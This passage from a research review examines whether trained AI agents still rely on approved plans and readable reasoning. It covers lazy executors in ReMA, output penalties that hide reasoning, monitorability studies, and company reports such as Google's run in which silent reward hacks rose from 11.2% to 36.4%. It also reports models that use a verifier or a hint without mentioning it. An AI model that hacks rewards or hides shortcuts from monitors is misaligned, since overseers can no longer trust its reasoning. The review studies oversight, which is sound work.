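A very high score can be a bad sign, because some plans go out of date. In the file-moving task, Mouseli and Moayedi tested cases where a file became locked after the agent had noted that it was unlocked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the locked file in 31 of 75 cases when its old notes were in the prompt, and in 10 of 75 when they weren't. An approver should therefore also test whether the agent stops and asks when a step no longer makes sense.

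To detect erosion, the experimenter would repeat the test with the same pairs of plans at several points in training. Each time, they would also need to check that the alternatives are still equally good. If training has made the agent much better at writing tests than scripts, for example, the agent may have a sensible reason to refuse the swap.

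## Planners and executors trained together on final results

Ought warned that optimising a whole system for one metric changes what its components mean. Researchers had already seen this in older machine-learning systems. They gave each part a job, trained all the parts together on the final result, and found that some parts no longer did their jobs. Something similar has since happened to a planner and an executor built from a language model.

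### Brief history: options, modules and concepts

In reinforcement learning, an option is a reusable routine, such as going to the next junction, with its own rule for when to stop. A higher-level policy picks an option, the option determines each action until it stops, and the policy then picks again. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained agents to learn options from their scores in Atari games. The options soon stopped after every action, so the agents made a new choice at each step, much as they would have without options.

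The drift comes from the learning rule. Let $Q(s,o)$ be the expected return from continuing option $o$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ the return from switching to the best option available. Training makes an option more likely to stop when $Q(s,o) - V(s)$ is negative. This difference is never positive, because no option has a higher return than the best one, so training can only make stopping more likely. Harb and colleagues added a penalty $\eta$ for switching, making the quantity $Q(s,o) - V(s) + \eta$. Without the penalty, an option worth 4.9 when the best is worth 5.0 would become more likely to stop, but with $\eta = 0.2$ it becomes more likely to continue. In Amidar, a game played on a grid, the options then lasted for long stretches and ended at intersections. The best setting raised the score from 512 to 880, although some other settings scored below 512.

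Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by running a single option throughout every episode. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes this failure and considers a general remedy for both an open problem.

Good performance can hide the loss of structure. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) tested an agent that navigated a four-room maze using options, which are routines that can last several steps. The agent needed 962.5 steps on average to reach its goal with one option and 117.4 with eight. When every option was forced to stop after one action, the average still fell from 963.2 steps with one option to 122.5 with eight, so letting routines last longer contributed almost nothing. Each option had settled on a bad action in about 60% of locations, but with eight options, it was unlikely that all of them would choose badly in the same place. Someone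 who saw only the improvement could easily have credited it to the hierarchy.

Neural module networks are closer to an approved plan, because a program fixes the steps before the network runs. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, studied one that decides whether a sentence correctly describes two images. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, filters out those that aren't black, counts both groups and compares the counts. They supplied correct programs but trained the modules, which carry out the steps, only on the final true-or-false answer. The network was right 71.2% of the time, but when they compared the objects each module selected with those people had marked, the match was only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.89 was achievable.

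This network would have passed an adherence audit, since its modules ran in the prescribed order every time. But the counting module had access to the image features and could do the finding and filtering itself. In one example, it returned the correct count although the finding module's output was mostly meaningless. The researchers raised the match to 0.47 by using a simpler counter without access to the image features, keeping irrelevant words out of the modules' input, and pretraining two of the modules on labelled objects. Accuracy fell to 68.7%, which seems a modest loss.

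A concept bottleneck model scores concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a bird has a curved beak, and predicts the final label from those scores alone. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a task with three independent hidden numbers, where the label was whether at least two were positive. The model had concepts for only the first two numbers. A classifier given the true values of those concepts reached an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.875, the highest possible from those values alone. The model trained jointly on the concepts and the label reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third number.

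Joint training is not the only cause of such leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that concept scores leaked even when trained without reference to any later task, because a confidence score contains more information than a yes or no. Leakage is also hard to measure on real data. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) could identify bird species from the annotated concepts only about 37% of the time, while common models exceed 70%. Errors in the annotations explain part of that gap, so leakage can't account for all of it. Some designs seem to avoid leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports no sign of it in its own model and strong leakage in an older one.

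### Two roles and one reward

Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReMA*, trained language models to divide mathematical problems between two roles. The planner, which they call the meta-thinking agent, breaks the problem down and decides what to do next. The executor, or reasoning agent, does the detailed work. They take turns:

$$x \to m_1 \to y_1 \to m_2 \to y_2 \to \dots \to m_T \to y_T,$$

where $x$ is the problem, $m_t$ a message from the planner, $y_t$ a reply from the executor, and $T$ the number of turns. The last reply contains the answer.

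In a simpler single-turn version, the roles can have separate copies of the model, and training updates one copy while the other stays frozen. In the multi-turn version, both roles use the same network, see the problem and the whole conversation so far, and differ only in their instructions. The planner can therefore do anything the executor can, and its original instructions don't forbid it from solving the problem itself.

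The main reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, and training spreads the credit over every turn. If the planner solves the problem in its first message and the executor only repeats the answer, both roles earn credit as if they had shared the work. Wan and colleagues saw the agents reverse roles under some reward settings.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that the executor often became what they call a lazy agent. One problem asked how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, calculated 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260, and marked the task as finished. The executor left its first reply blank and then gave 2,520. After training with Zhang and colleagues' method, the planner prompted the executor to identify the repeated letters,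 and the executor found both pairs and calculated 1,260.

### How the study measured influence

To measure the effect of a message, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to every token in it, across all layers, and compared the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which for word probabilities $P$ and $Q$ is

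$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

If blocking changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If it changes the odds between two words from 90/10 to 50/50, the divergence is about 0.37.

Both roles had substantial influence before training. After ReMA training, the executor's influence was much lower than the planner's. A new set of prompts, which told the executor never to give trivial replies and the planner not to calculate the final answer, narrowed the gap but didn't restore the executor's original influence. The test problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

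| Agents | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA, with prompts against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' method | 78.4% |

The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is three problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Across seven sets of problems, average accuracy rose from 50.2% for untrained models to 52.0% with ReMA. But a single model trained on final answers averaged 55.1%, so the second role seems to have added nothing useful and may have got in the way.

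In a longer training run, the executor's influence rose slightly, then fell steadily towards zero while the planner's grew. Training broke down after about 150 steps, when the reward dropped to zero, and this may explain part of the decline. It can't explain all of it, because the model that scored 74.4% was still working well and its executor was already idle.

The influence measure covers only the next message, so it would miss a calculation that the planner ignored at first and used three turns later. It also adds little when the executor sends a blank reply. The score is correctly close to zero, because the reply contains almost nothing to block, but a reader of the conversation could already see that the executor was idle.

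### The planner took over the work

The executor contributed less and less while the planner did the work, but it did not override the plan. By the end, its replies may have depended on the planner's messages more than ever, since it often just copied or summarised them. Swapping one planner message for another would probably have changed the answer a great deal. An executor can therefore score high on dependence on a plan even when the division of labour has completely failed.

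An approver could be worse off even though the executor never disobeys, because an executor that copies the planner doesn't give the problem the second look that having two roles appears to provide. In the "ELLIPSE" example, an executor that did its own work would have had a chance to catch the planner's mistake.

The planner in ReMA writes new instructions after each reply, and nobody approves them. If a person had to approve a fixed plan before work began, the planner couldn't gradually take over in the same way. Joint training could still teach it to put the solution in the plan. A coding planner might replace "find the fault and repair it" with the exact edit to make. The approver would see the edit, but the planner would already have searched for the fault without an approved plan.

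### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of ReMA's training objective. The objective divides each run's contribution by its number of turns, so that long conversations don't dominate training. If $Z_t$ is the contribution of turn $t$ before the division, the update from that turn is

$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}.$$

Their theorem compares a short run and a long run that begin identically and earn the same final reward. With $T_S$ and $T_L$ turns respectively, the sizes of their updates satisfy

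$$\frac{\|g_t^S\|}{\|g_t^L\|} = \frac{T_L}{T_S}\cdot\frac{\|Z_t^S\|}{\|Z_t^L\|}.$$

The short run gets the larger update unless the long run's contribution before division is at least $T_L/T_S$ times the short run's. The proof omits two standard parts of the objective, one that clips large updates and another that keeps the model near its starting point.

Suppose the planner can solve a problem alone in two turns or share the work with the executor over six. Give a correct run a credit of +1 and an incorrect one −1, and let the undivided contributions be equal in size. The push on each turn is then:

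| Result | Two turns | Six turns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.50 | +0.17 |
| Incorrect | −0.50 | −0.17 |

A correct short run reinforces the choice to work alone three times as strongly as a correct long run reinforces the choice to share. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training favours fewer turns whether runs succeed or fail, because a failed short run receives a smaller penalty than a failed long one. But under their formula, the failed short run in the table receives three times the penalty of the failed long run.

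This matters because the larger rewards and penalties can cancel out. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing the short route, and let $s_S$ and $s_L$ be the success rates of the two routes. If each route always takes the same number of turns and training measures rewards against their average, the expected gradient on the logit of $p$ is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(s_S - s_L)\left(\frac{1-p}{T_S} + \frac{p}{T_L}\right).$$

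The last bracket is always positive, so the direction depends only on which route succeeds more often. Dividing by the number of turns changes the speed. The theorem correctly describes the size of individual updates but doesn't prove that training will move towards short runs.

Dividing by the number of turns can produce a real bias if length and success are linked within a route. Suppose working alone succeeds half the time, taking two turns when it succeeds and six when it fails. The average push toward working alone is then $0.5 \times 0.50 - 0.5 \times 0.17$, or about +0.17, even if sharing the work succeeds just as often. Zhang and colleagues found that runs with blank or copied replies were consistently shorter than others during the first 20 training steps. To establish the bias, they would also need to show how length and success were related in those runs.

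### Rewarding influence

Zhang and colleagues removed the division and added credit for influence. For each message, they compared the probability of the next message with and without the current one in the history:

$$\log P(\text{next} \mid \text{full history}) - \log P(\text{next} \mid \text{history without this message}).$$

The score is positive when the message made the next one more likely. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order. Taken literally, that would reward messages for making the next one less likely, so it is probably a slip.)

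A score from a single conversation depends heavily on the exact wording, so the researchers averaged the scores of messages with nearly the same meaning across many attempts. This avoided generating extra continuations. They rescaled the average and gave it a weight of 0.1 alongside the credit for the final answer. They also trained the executor to discard its earlier replies and restart when those replies had become misleading, and rewarded restarts that made a correct final answer more likely or an incorrect one less likely.

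With this method, the influence of both roles rose during training. That alone is weak evidence of better teamwork, because training rewarded influence, and a misleading message can also influence the next one. The accuracy results are more persuasive. The method averaged 58.4% on the seven sets of problems, compared with 55.1% for the single model. Some of this gain may come from the restart training, which began with worked examples that the other systems didn't have.

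Zhang and colleagues tried scoring each turn with a separate model that judges mathematical steps, but training collapsed after only 30 training steps. They blame reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise the judge's scores without doing better work. But their formula adds the judge's score to the ratio between the new and old models' probabilities, not to the reward. If they implemented it that way, the formula could have destabilised training, so the collapse is poor evidence against process supervision.

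### How much of the problem comes from outcome reward

Outcome reward allowed the executor to stay idle because a correct answer earned the same reward whichever role did the work. The same incentive problem arises when an agent can either follow a plan or take a shortcut. Shared weights probably made the problem worse by giving the planner all of the executor's abilities. Dividing by the number of turns may also have helped tip training towards an idle executor.

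The study's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, suggest that the loss function was only part of the problem. On OlympiadBench, a difficult set of problems, ReMA scored 42.6% and the full method scored 52.3%. Without influence credit, the method scored 45.3%, so the corrected loss and the restarts together produced less than half of the gain. With influence credit and restarts, but with the division still in the loss, it scored 47.9%.

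However, these are accuracy scores, and the ablations don't report the executor's influence in each version. A cleaner experiment would train ReMA with only the division removed and track the executor's influence throughout. Repeating it with separate networks for the two roles would show how much shared weights matter.

Research on multi-agent systems more broadly also suggests that a shared reward can cause problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free-riding as an open problem, which arises because agents that say almost nothing receive the same credit as the others. It separately lists the tendency of joint training to send most of the work to one agent. One possible remedy is to estimate what would have happened without each agent's contribution, but *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent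 Collaboration* (2026) notes that simple versions of this require too much computation for long texts.

### Later training studies

Several later systems change which component is trained or what is rewarded. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) first trains the executor to understand and follow a frozen planner's plans, then freezes the executor and trains the planner. The planner can't learn to take over the executor's work while it is frozen, but in the second stage it could still learn to write plans that leave the executor little to do.

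*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) rewards a planner partly for how much its reasoning raises an executor's success rate, and tracks that benefit during training. On coding tasks, estimating the benefit from three comparisons worked better than using one or five. Without the reward for helping the executor, the planner could score highly for coherent reasoning that was too abstract for the executor or even misleading. The method directly addresses useless plans, but a planner that hands over a complete solution would also raise the executor's success rate.

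In *HiPER* (2026), training may have made planning more useful on household tasks. Asking a small, untrained model to plan before acting lowered its success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%. After reinforcement learning, models that planned did better than models that didn't, by 13.1 percentage points with one algorithm and 4.4 with another. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training always makes plans useless. But these are success rates, and the planning format could have raised them without the models following the content of each plan. Swapping the plans at several points in training would help show whether the models followed them.

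*Plan Before Search* (2026) describes the opposite failure from the lazy executor. It trained several models to write subquestions before searching for information. In an example from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model kept the required format, but its reasoning was unrelated to its planned subquestions and didn't use the evidence it retrieved. Under the same reward and training settings, another model became unstable late in training, and a third collapsed because it had never learned to combine evidence reliably.

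## Controlled experiments on what speeds up or slows the loss of structure

Training on final results left one executor idle, yet in other systems it seemed to make planning more useful. Several research groups have looked for the cause of this difference by changing one condition and keeping the rest the same. Most of their experiments concern a model's own chain of thought, and many measure monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell from the chain what the model is doing and why. Monitorability differs from dependence, because a model can rely completely on notes that nobody else can read.

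### Rewards that work against each other

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) classify training set-ups by comparing the reward for the result with any reward for the reasoning. The two are aligned if the same text helps to earn both. They are in conflict if the text that helps the model get the right result lowers its reward for reasoning, and orthogonal if earning one does not affect the other. On this view, conflict should make reasoning harder to monitor, alignment should make it easier, and orthogonal rewards should change little.

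In their coin-flip task, a length penalty made the reasoning unreadable. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a coin starts heads up, ten people in turn either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must name the side that ends up on top. A right answer earns 1 point, and each word of reasoning subtracts 0.005. Tracking the coin correctly in ten sentences of eight words earns 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Guessing with no reasoning earns 0.50 on average, and tracking the coin with a single symbol for each person earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. This scoring rewards the model for tracking the coin in writing but not for making the writing readable.

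The model in this example still depends on what it writes. With an approved plan, the penalty would apply to the agent's working notes, since training doesn't rewrite the plan. The approver could then have a plan in plain English and a log in private shorthand, which would be hard to compare.

### Penalties on the output that change the reasoning

Drori and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found two mechanisms by which penalising only a model's output can also change its reasoning. A developer might penalise only the output because penalising the reasoning can teach the model to hide a behaviour without giving it up.

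The same weights produce both texts, so a model that learns not to mention something in its output may become less likely to mention it anywhere. The output also follows from the reasoning. Suppose the model writes reasoning $c$ and then output $o$ on task $x$, and earns a task reward $T$ minus a penalty $P(o)$. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(T - P(o))\,(\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(o \mid x, c))\big].$$

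Multiplying out the brackets gives the term $-P(o)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x)$, which makes whatever reasoning came before a penalised output less likely. If frank reasoning leads to a penalised output 60% of the time and guarded reasoning 10% of the time, a penalty of 1 point gives guarded reasoning an average advantage of 0.5 points, even though the penalty depends only on the output.

Each mechanism has its own remedy. "Mind and face" uses separate models for the reasoning and the output, so the two no longer share weights. "Reward targeting" removes the term described above from the update. Drori and colleagues tested both remedies in three settings and averaged their results over ten runs.

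In the first setting, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer by running a Python script. The researchers had randomised the answer, so the only reliable way to get it was to read it in the verifier, the script that checked it. They penalised outputs that mentioned the verifier. The model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the solution less often. Using both remedies removed this drop in mentions entirely and kept the reward high.

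The second setting asked Qwen-14B to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing the fully expanded derivative in the output. The expanded form disappeared from the reasoning too, and the two remedies restored most of it at the same reward. The researchers accept that this isn't concealment, because they had penalised writing out the expanded form itself. This setting may still be the more relevant one for plans, because a rule about what the answer could contain changed how the model did the work.

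In the third setting, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were random but appeared in a hint. Under a penalty for mentioning the hint in its output, the model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less in its reasoning. Either remedy alone kept the reasoning informative but lowered the reward, and the two together brought the reward close to zero. The published abstract calls the remedies a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain in monitorability or performance with no loss in the other, which fits the first two settings but not this one.

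If an overseer marks agents down for saying in their closing reports that they skipped a step of an approved plan, the same mechanisms may lead the agents to stop mentioning skipped steps in their working notes too, which an auditor would use to check the reports. This could happen even if graders never see the notes. Companies have also accidentally exposed reasoning to graders during real training runs.

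### When the scene already settles the decision

The theoretical case for erosion assumes that the executor can work out what to do without its plan. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested that condition in *Reasoning as a Distribution*, using actual plans for simulated robots. Each plan is a short list of numbers that encodes a decision, such as which of two bowls to pick up, and an executor turns it into movement. The executor learned by imitating demonstrations, without outcome reward.

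To measure redundancy, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the demonstrated decision $y$ from $c$, the robot's internal encoding of the camera image and the instruction. With $m$ possible decisions, the score is

$$\tilde{R} = 1 - \frac{H(y \mid c)}{\ln m},$$

where $H(y \mid c)$ is the classifier's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy on scenes it hasn't seen. If it can only guess between two bowls, $H = \ln 2$ and the score is 0. If it always predicts the right bowl with certainty, the score is 1. A classifier that was 88% confident every time, and right 88% of the time, would score about 0.47.

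The score was also 0.47 when the demonstrations came from the robot's own habits, because the scene often revealed which bowl it would choose. Cercola and colleagues then replaced these demonstrations with pairs in which the robot chose each bowl in an identical scene, and the score fell to 0. They kept the tasks, the executor's design and the training recipe the same, and trained six versions on each set of demonstrations.

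For the steering test, they gave the executor a plan for one bowl and then a plan for the other. The steering range is the share of runs that reached the first bowl when the plan asked for it, minus the share that reached it when the plan asked for the second. It is 0 if the plan makes no difference and 1 if the executor always obeys. These figures count only runs in which the robot grasped a bowl:

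| Demonstrations | Redundancy | Obeyed plan for bowl 1 | Obeyed plan for bowl 2 | Steering range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's habits | 0.47 | 89.7% | 29.4% | 0.19 |
| Both choices in each scene | 0.00 | 97.4% | 67.2% | 0.65 |

Someone who approved only plans for bowl 1 would have seen the habit-trained robot comply in about 90% of runs, but it would also have gone to bowl 1 in about 70% of runs when the plan said bowl 2.

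A second experiment replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the habit scenes. The steering range was 0.24 with none replaced, and rose to 0.44, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.64 as more were replaced. Most of the gain came from replacing the first half, so a developer may not need to pair every scene.

Another test hid the target partway through the task. A robot that kept its earlier plan did up to 28 percentage points better than a matched robot without one, and the advantage faded when the target stayed visible for longer. This supports the same principle, since the plan helped when it held information the robot could no longer see.

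The redundancy scores are unreliable. The method that gave 0.47 for the habit scenes gave only 0.06 in the second experiment, which covered fewer tasks and counted each training episode once. However, three ways of estimating redundancy ranked the five mixtures in the same order. The researchers predicted four effect sizes in advance, and all four predictions were wrong. Using plans also lowered the robot's rate of grasping anything by about 25 percentage points, and pairing the scenes didn't fix that. The paired demonstrations probably also gave the executor more practice at reaching the less usual bowl, so some of the improvement may come from skill rather than greater use of the plan.

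The bigger obstacle to applying the result here is the training method. In the paired scenes, an executor that ignores its plan imitates the wrong demonstration about half the time, so training corrects it, but an outcome reward that accepts either bowl would not. To get a similar effect with outcome reward, a developer would need tasks where the plan makes a choice that the task description leaves open, and a grader that checks that choice. For a coding agent, this could be a bug with two good fixes and a grader that accepts only the one named in the plan.

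### How much outcome training

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) is more reassuring about outcome training because it found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even at the scale of frontier models.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) uses OpenAI's score to track two smaller models over 800 steps of training on correctness and format. In the main tests, a question comes with a hint, and a second language model, the judge, reads the chain of thought to decide whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced cases the judge correctly flags multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A judge that flags 80% of the influenced cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores 0.

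Within the first 300 steps, the score rose by between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500, it changed by between −0.04 with only maths problems and +0.09 with a mixture of every type. The early figures use the best score reached in that period, and the later ones start from that peak, so the contrast is probably partly due to luck. These figures are also averages, and some individual results got worse. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions made it considerably less monitorable on code and on a test of deliberate underperformance.

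Training on instructions with strict constraints helped most. Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.64 after 600 steps on the other data and 600 on these instructions, compared with 0.54 without them. The smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reached 0.57 instead of 0.42. The comparison models trained for only 800 steps rather than 1,200, but models trained for 800 steps on a mixture that included the instructions also beat them (0.63 and 0.50). Obeying written constraints is close to what an approver wants from an executor, so it would be worth testing whether the same data makes models depend more on a plan.

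A model can score higher on monitorability without relying more on its reasoning. As monitorability rose, the models tended to pay more attention to the prompt and less to their reasoning when answering. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model could score well this way while its reasoning is only a rationalisation. They therefore also swapped the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed to match. The results mostly agreed with the monitorability scores for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the smaller model.

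They also varied the maximum response length during training, using maths problems and the smaller model. The average score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. So pressure to be brief doesn't always make reasoning unreadable, as it did in the coin-flip task, perhaps because these chains had more padding to cut. OpenAI found that longer chains were generally easier to monitor, but it compared how long models reasoned when answering, not the length limits used in training.

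*FaithRL* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that need several facts, and used a language model to compare each reasoning step with a reference solution. Before training, 51.4% of the steps were faithful. Two standard training methods did not meaningfully improve that share, which rose substantially only when training rewarded the steps themselves.

The results for agents are worse. *RAGEN-2* (2026) measured how easily an agent's reasoning could be matched to the input that prompted it, as a proxy for their mutual information $I(X;Z)$. This measure fell well before task success did. The reasoning still varied between attempts, so a few examples would have looked fresh, but it had less and less to do with the task. It also grew steadily shorter in all eight environments. If a planner's output changed in the same way, its plans would become empty, and a developer who tracked only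 the success rate would find out late.

These results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's score mostly measures what a reader can detect. Yu and colleagues tested dependence and found that it often fell, rising reliably only on puzzle tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. A model could easily do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

### What the model can already do

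A model's state before outcome training seems to matter at least as much as how long it trains. On the eight tasks where Yu and colleagues supplied worked reasoning before outcome training, they varied the number of examples. With no examples, their measure of reliance fell from about 0.10 to 0.05. With 2 or 8, it ended between 0.18 and 0.28, and with 64 or 512 it reached about 0.40, so this precaution seems to need relatively few examples.

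*Plan Before Search* provides related evidence from models that plan their subquestions. The reward depends on more than outcomes, because an answer with no correct words can still earn partial credit for its format and for reasoning that matches the planned subquestions. Qwen2.5-3B-Base trained stably when it learned to condense retrieved documents before learning to plan, but it collapsed when the researchers reversed the order.

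They then used the successful model to write 4,500 worked examples and trained other models on them before reinforcement learning. This worked for all 12 models they tried. Planning raised accuracy on multi-step questions by an average of 5.3 percentage points over versions without it, or about 4 points excluding one comparison in which the version without planning failed to train. Examples from a much larger model worked less well, and training that began from them often collapsed. These results show that the models could learn to plan and benefit from it, but the study didn't test whether swapping plans changed the searches.

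*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) suggests why the order matters. It reports that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks that require gathering information over several turns raised the reward but didn't improve the model's choices about what to ask, and sometimes made them worse. A model that can't use an answer gets little extra reward for asking a good question, so training does little to reinforce good questions.

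The same could happen to an early step in an approved plan. For example, a test that reproduces a bug is useful only if the agent can learn from how it fails. An agent that is bad at reading test failures may drop the test or write it carelessly, even though the test would be valuable to an agent that reads them well. The approver might do better to improve the agent's ability to read test failures than to insist on the test.

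### Harder tasks and larger models

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a correct chain of thought, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

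The type of alteration explains some of this, because only the maths problems were altered by changing numbers. But when the researchers also changed numbers in harder, multi-step arithmetic, the error rate was 64.5%. The automatic scoring was a larger problem, because it marked some right answers on the reasoning tasks as wrong. People who relabelled a random sample put the three rates at 0%, 15% and 24%, which is a weaker trend in the same direction.

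This broadly supports the argument that models depend on written steps when a task is too hard to do without them. However, the usual problem with inserted errors applies, since the model may simply have caught more of them in the easy problems. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving the text unchanged and reading the model's likely answer from its internal activations. On easier questions, the answer was often present in the activations from the start, long before a reader could identify it from the written reasoning, while on harder questions the gap was smaller.

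Reasoning training may weaken the pattern. On the same three sets, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B carried altered steps through to wrong answers in only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases. Jia and Mu think it had learned to check its work. That would be useful in an executor, which should question a bad step in its plan. However, the model differs from Gemma in too many ways to isolate the effect of training.

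Harder tasks also seem to make reasoning less readable. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, monitorability fell as logic puzzles got larger. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that several models mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, especially on difficult questions, then gave a clear final answer. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, so at least some of the models were apparently using text that people couldn't follow.

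Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model for 400 steps on problems of different difficulty. Its average monitorability was 0.39 after easy problems and 0.21 after hard ones, which it had initially solved in at most half of its attempts. On maths, the scores were 0.45 and 0.06. They suspect that correct answers to the hard problems were too rare for the reward to establish any consistent way of reasoning.

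The evidence on model size is thin. Across 14 models, larger ones tended to produce less legible reasoning than smaller ones trained in the same way. OpenAI found that a small model given more time to reason could match a larger model's performance and be easier to monitor, although it used more computing power. Size may matter mostly because it changes which tasks are easy. In Jia and Mu's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was much less accurate than the slightly larger Gemma, and it carried through 57.2% of altered steps overall, compared with Gemma's 27.8%. A plan that a weak model needs could therefore become redundant when the developer switches to a stronger one, even without further training on that task.

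Nearly all the language-model experiments use tasks with one exact answer. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) identifies the same limitation in earlier work on chains of thought. Approved plans often cover work with many acceptable results, where an agent has more room to ignore the plan's choices and still earn the reward. The table below grades how well the experiments establish each effect in what they tested. Establishing the same effect in approved plans would take more evidence.

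| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence | Object tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty on steps the model needs to write | Reasoning becomes unreadable, though the model may still depend on it | Moderate: a clear mechanism, but a simple task | Chain of thought |
| Penalty on what the output mentions | The same content disappears from the reasoning | Fairly strong: three settings, ten runs each, small models | Chain of thought |
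| Scene or task already settles the decision | Executor uses the plan less | Fairly strong for simulated robots trained by imitation, untested with outcome reward | Plan |
| More outcome training | Monitorability rises early, then levels off; dependence falls on many tasks | Moderate: studies measure different things | Chain of thought |
| Instruction-following data in training | Reasoning becomes easier to monitor | Moderate: two small models | Chain of thought |
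| A few dozen worked examples before outcome training | Model relies more on its reasoning | Moderate: eight puzzle tasks | Chain of thought |
| Model lacks a skill that later steps need | Training on plans collapses | Weak: one model trained in both orders, with some reward for following the plan | Plan |
| Harder tasks at test time | More dependence, less readable text | Moderate: several methods agree, but errors are also harder to notice | Chain of thought |
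| Training problems that are too hard | Reasoning is less monitorable | Weak: one small model | Chain of thought |
| Larger model | Reasoning is less legible | Weak: size is hard to separate from ability | Chain of thought |

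## Reports from companies' own training runs

In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that a training signal had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Researchers had applied this kind of pressure on purpose in laboratory experiments, mostly to small models. The companies' accidents are closer to natural experiments, because the companies had to try to work out the effects afterwards. Google found that its model mentioned its shortcuts less often but kept taking them. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, and Anthropic was unsure how much its models had changed.

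### Google's misplaced penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

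Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail, from a small run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that were silent, meaning the model didn't mention them, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

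The number of hacks the model admitted to probably fell by much less than 61%. If there were 100 hacks at the start and, taking the 26% at face value, 126 at the end, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and admitted ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The model may have described many of its shortcuts in fewer or milder words. An overseer who counted hacking terms would have thought the penalty was working well, even though hacking had probably increased.

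In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The cause of the rise in hack-like solutions is less clear, because rewarding results can teach a model shortcuts without any pressure on its reasoning. The evidence is also limited because Google analysed its own runs, and two runs can differ by chance.

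### OpenAI's graders

OpenAI built a system to detect training on chains of thought and used it to scan past runs. The scan found that language models grading some of OpenAI's recent models had been able to read those models' reasoning. According to OpenAI's post, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The post is somewhat unclear about whether that is a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or of one portion.

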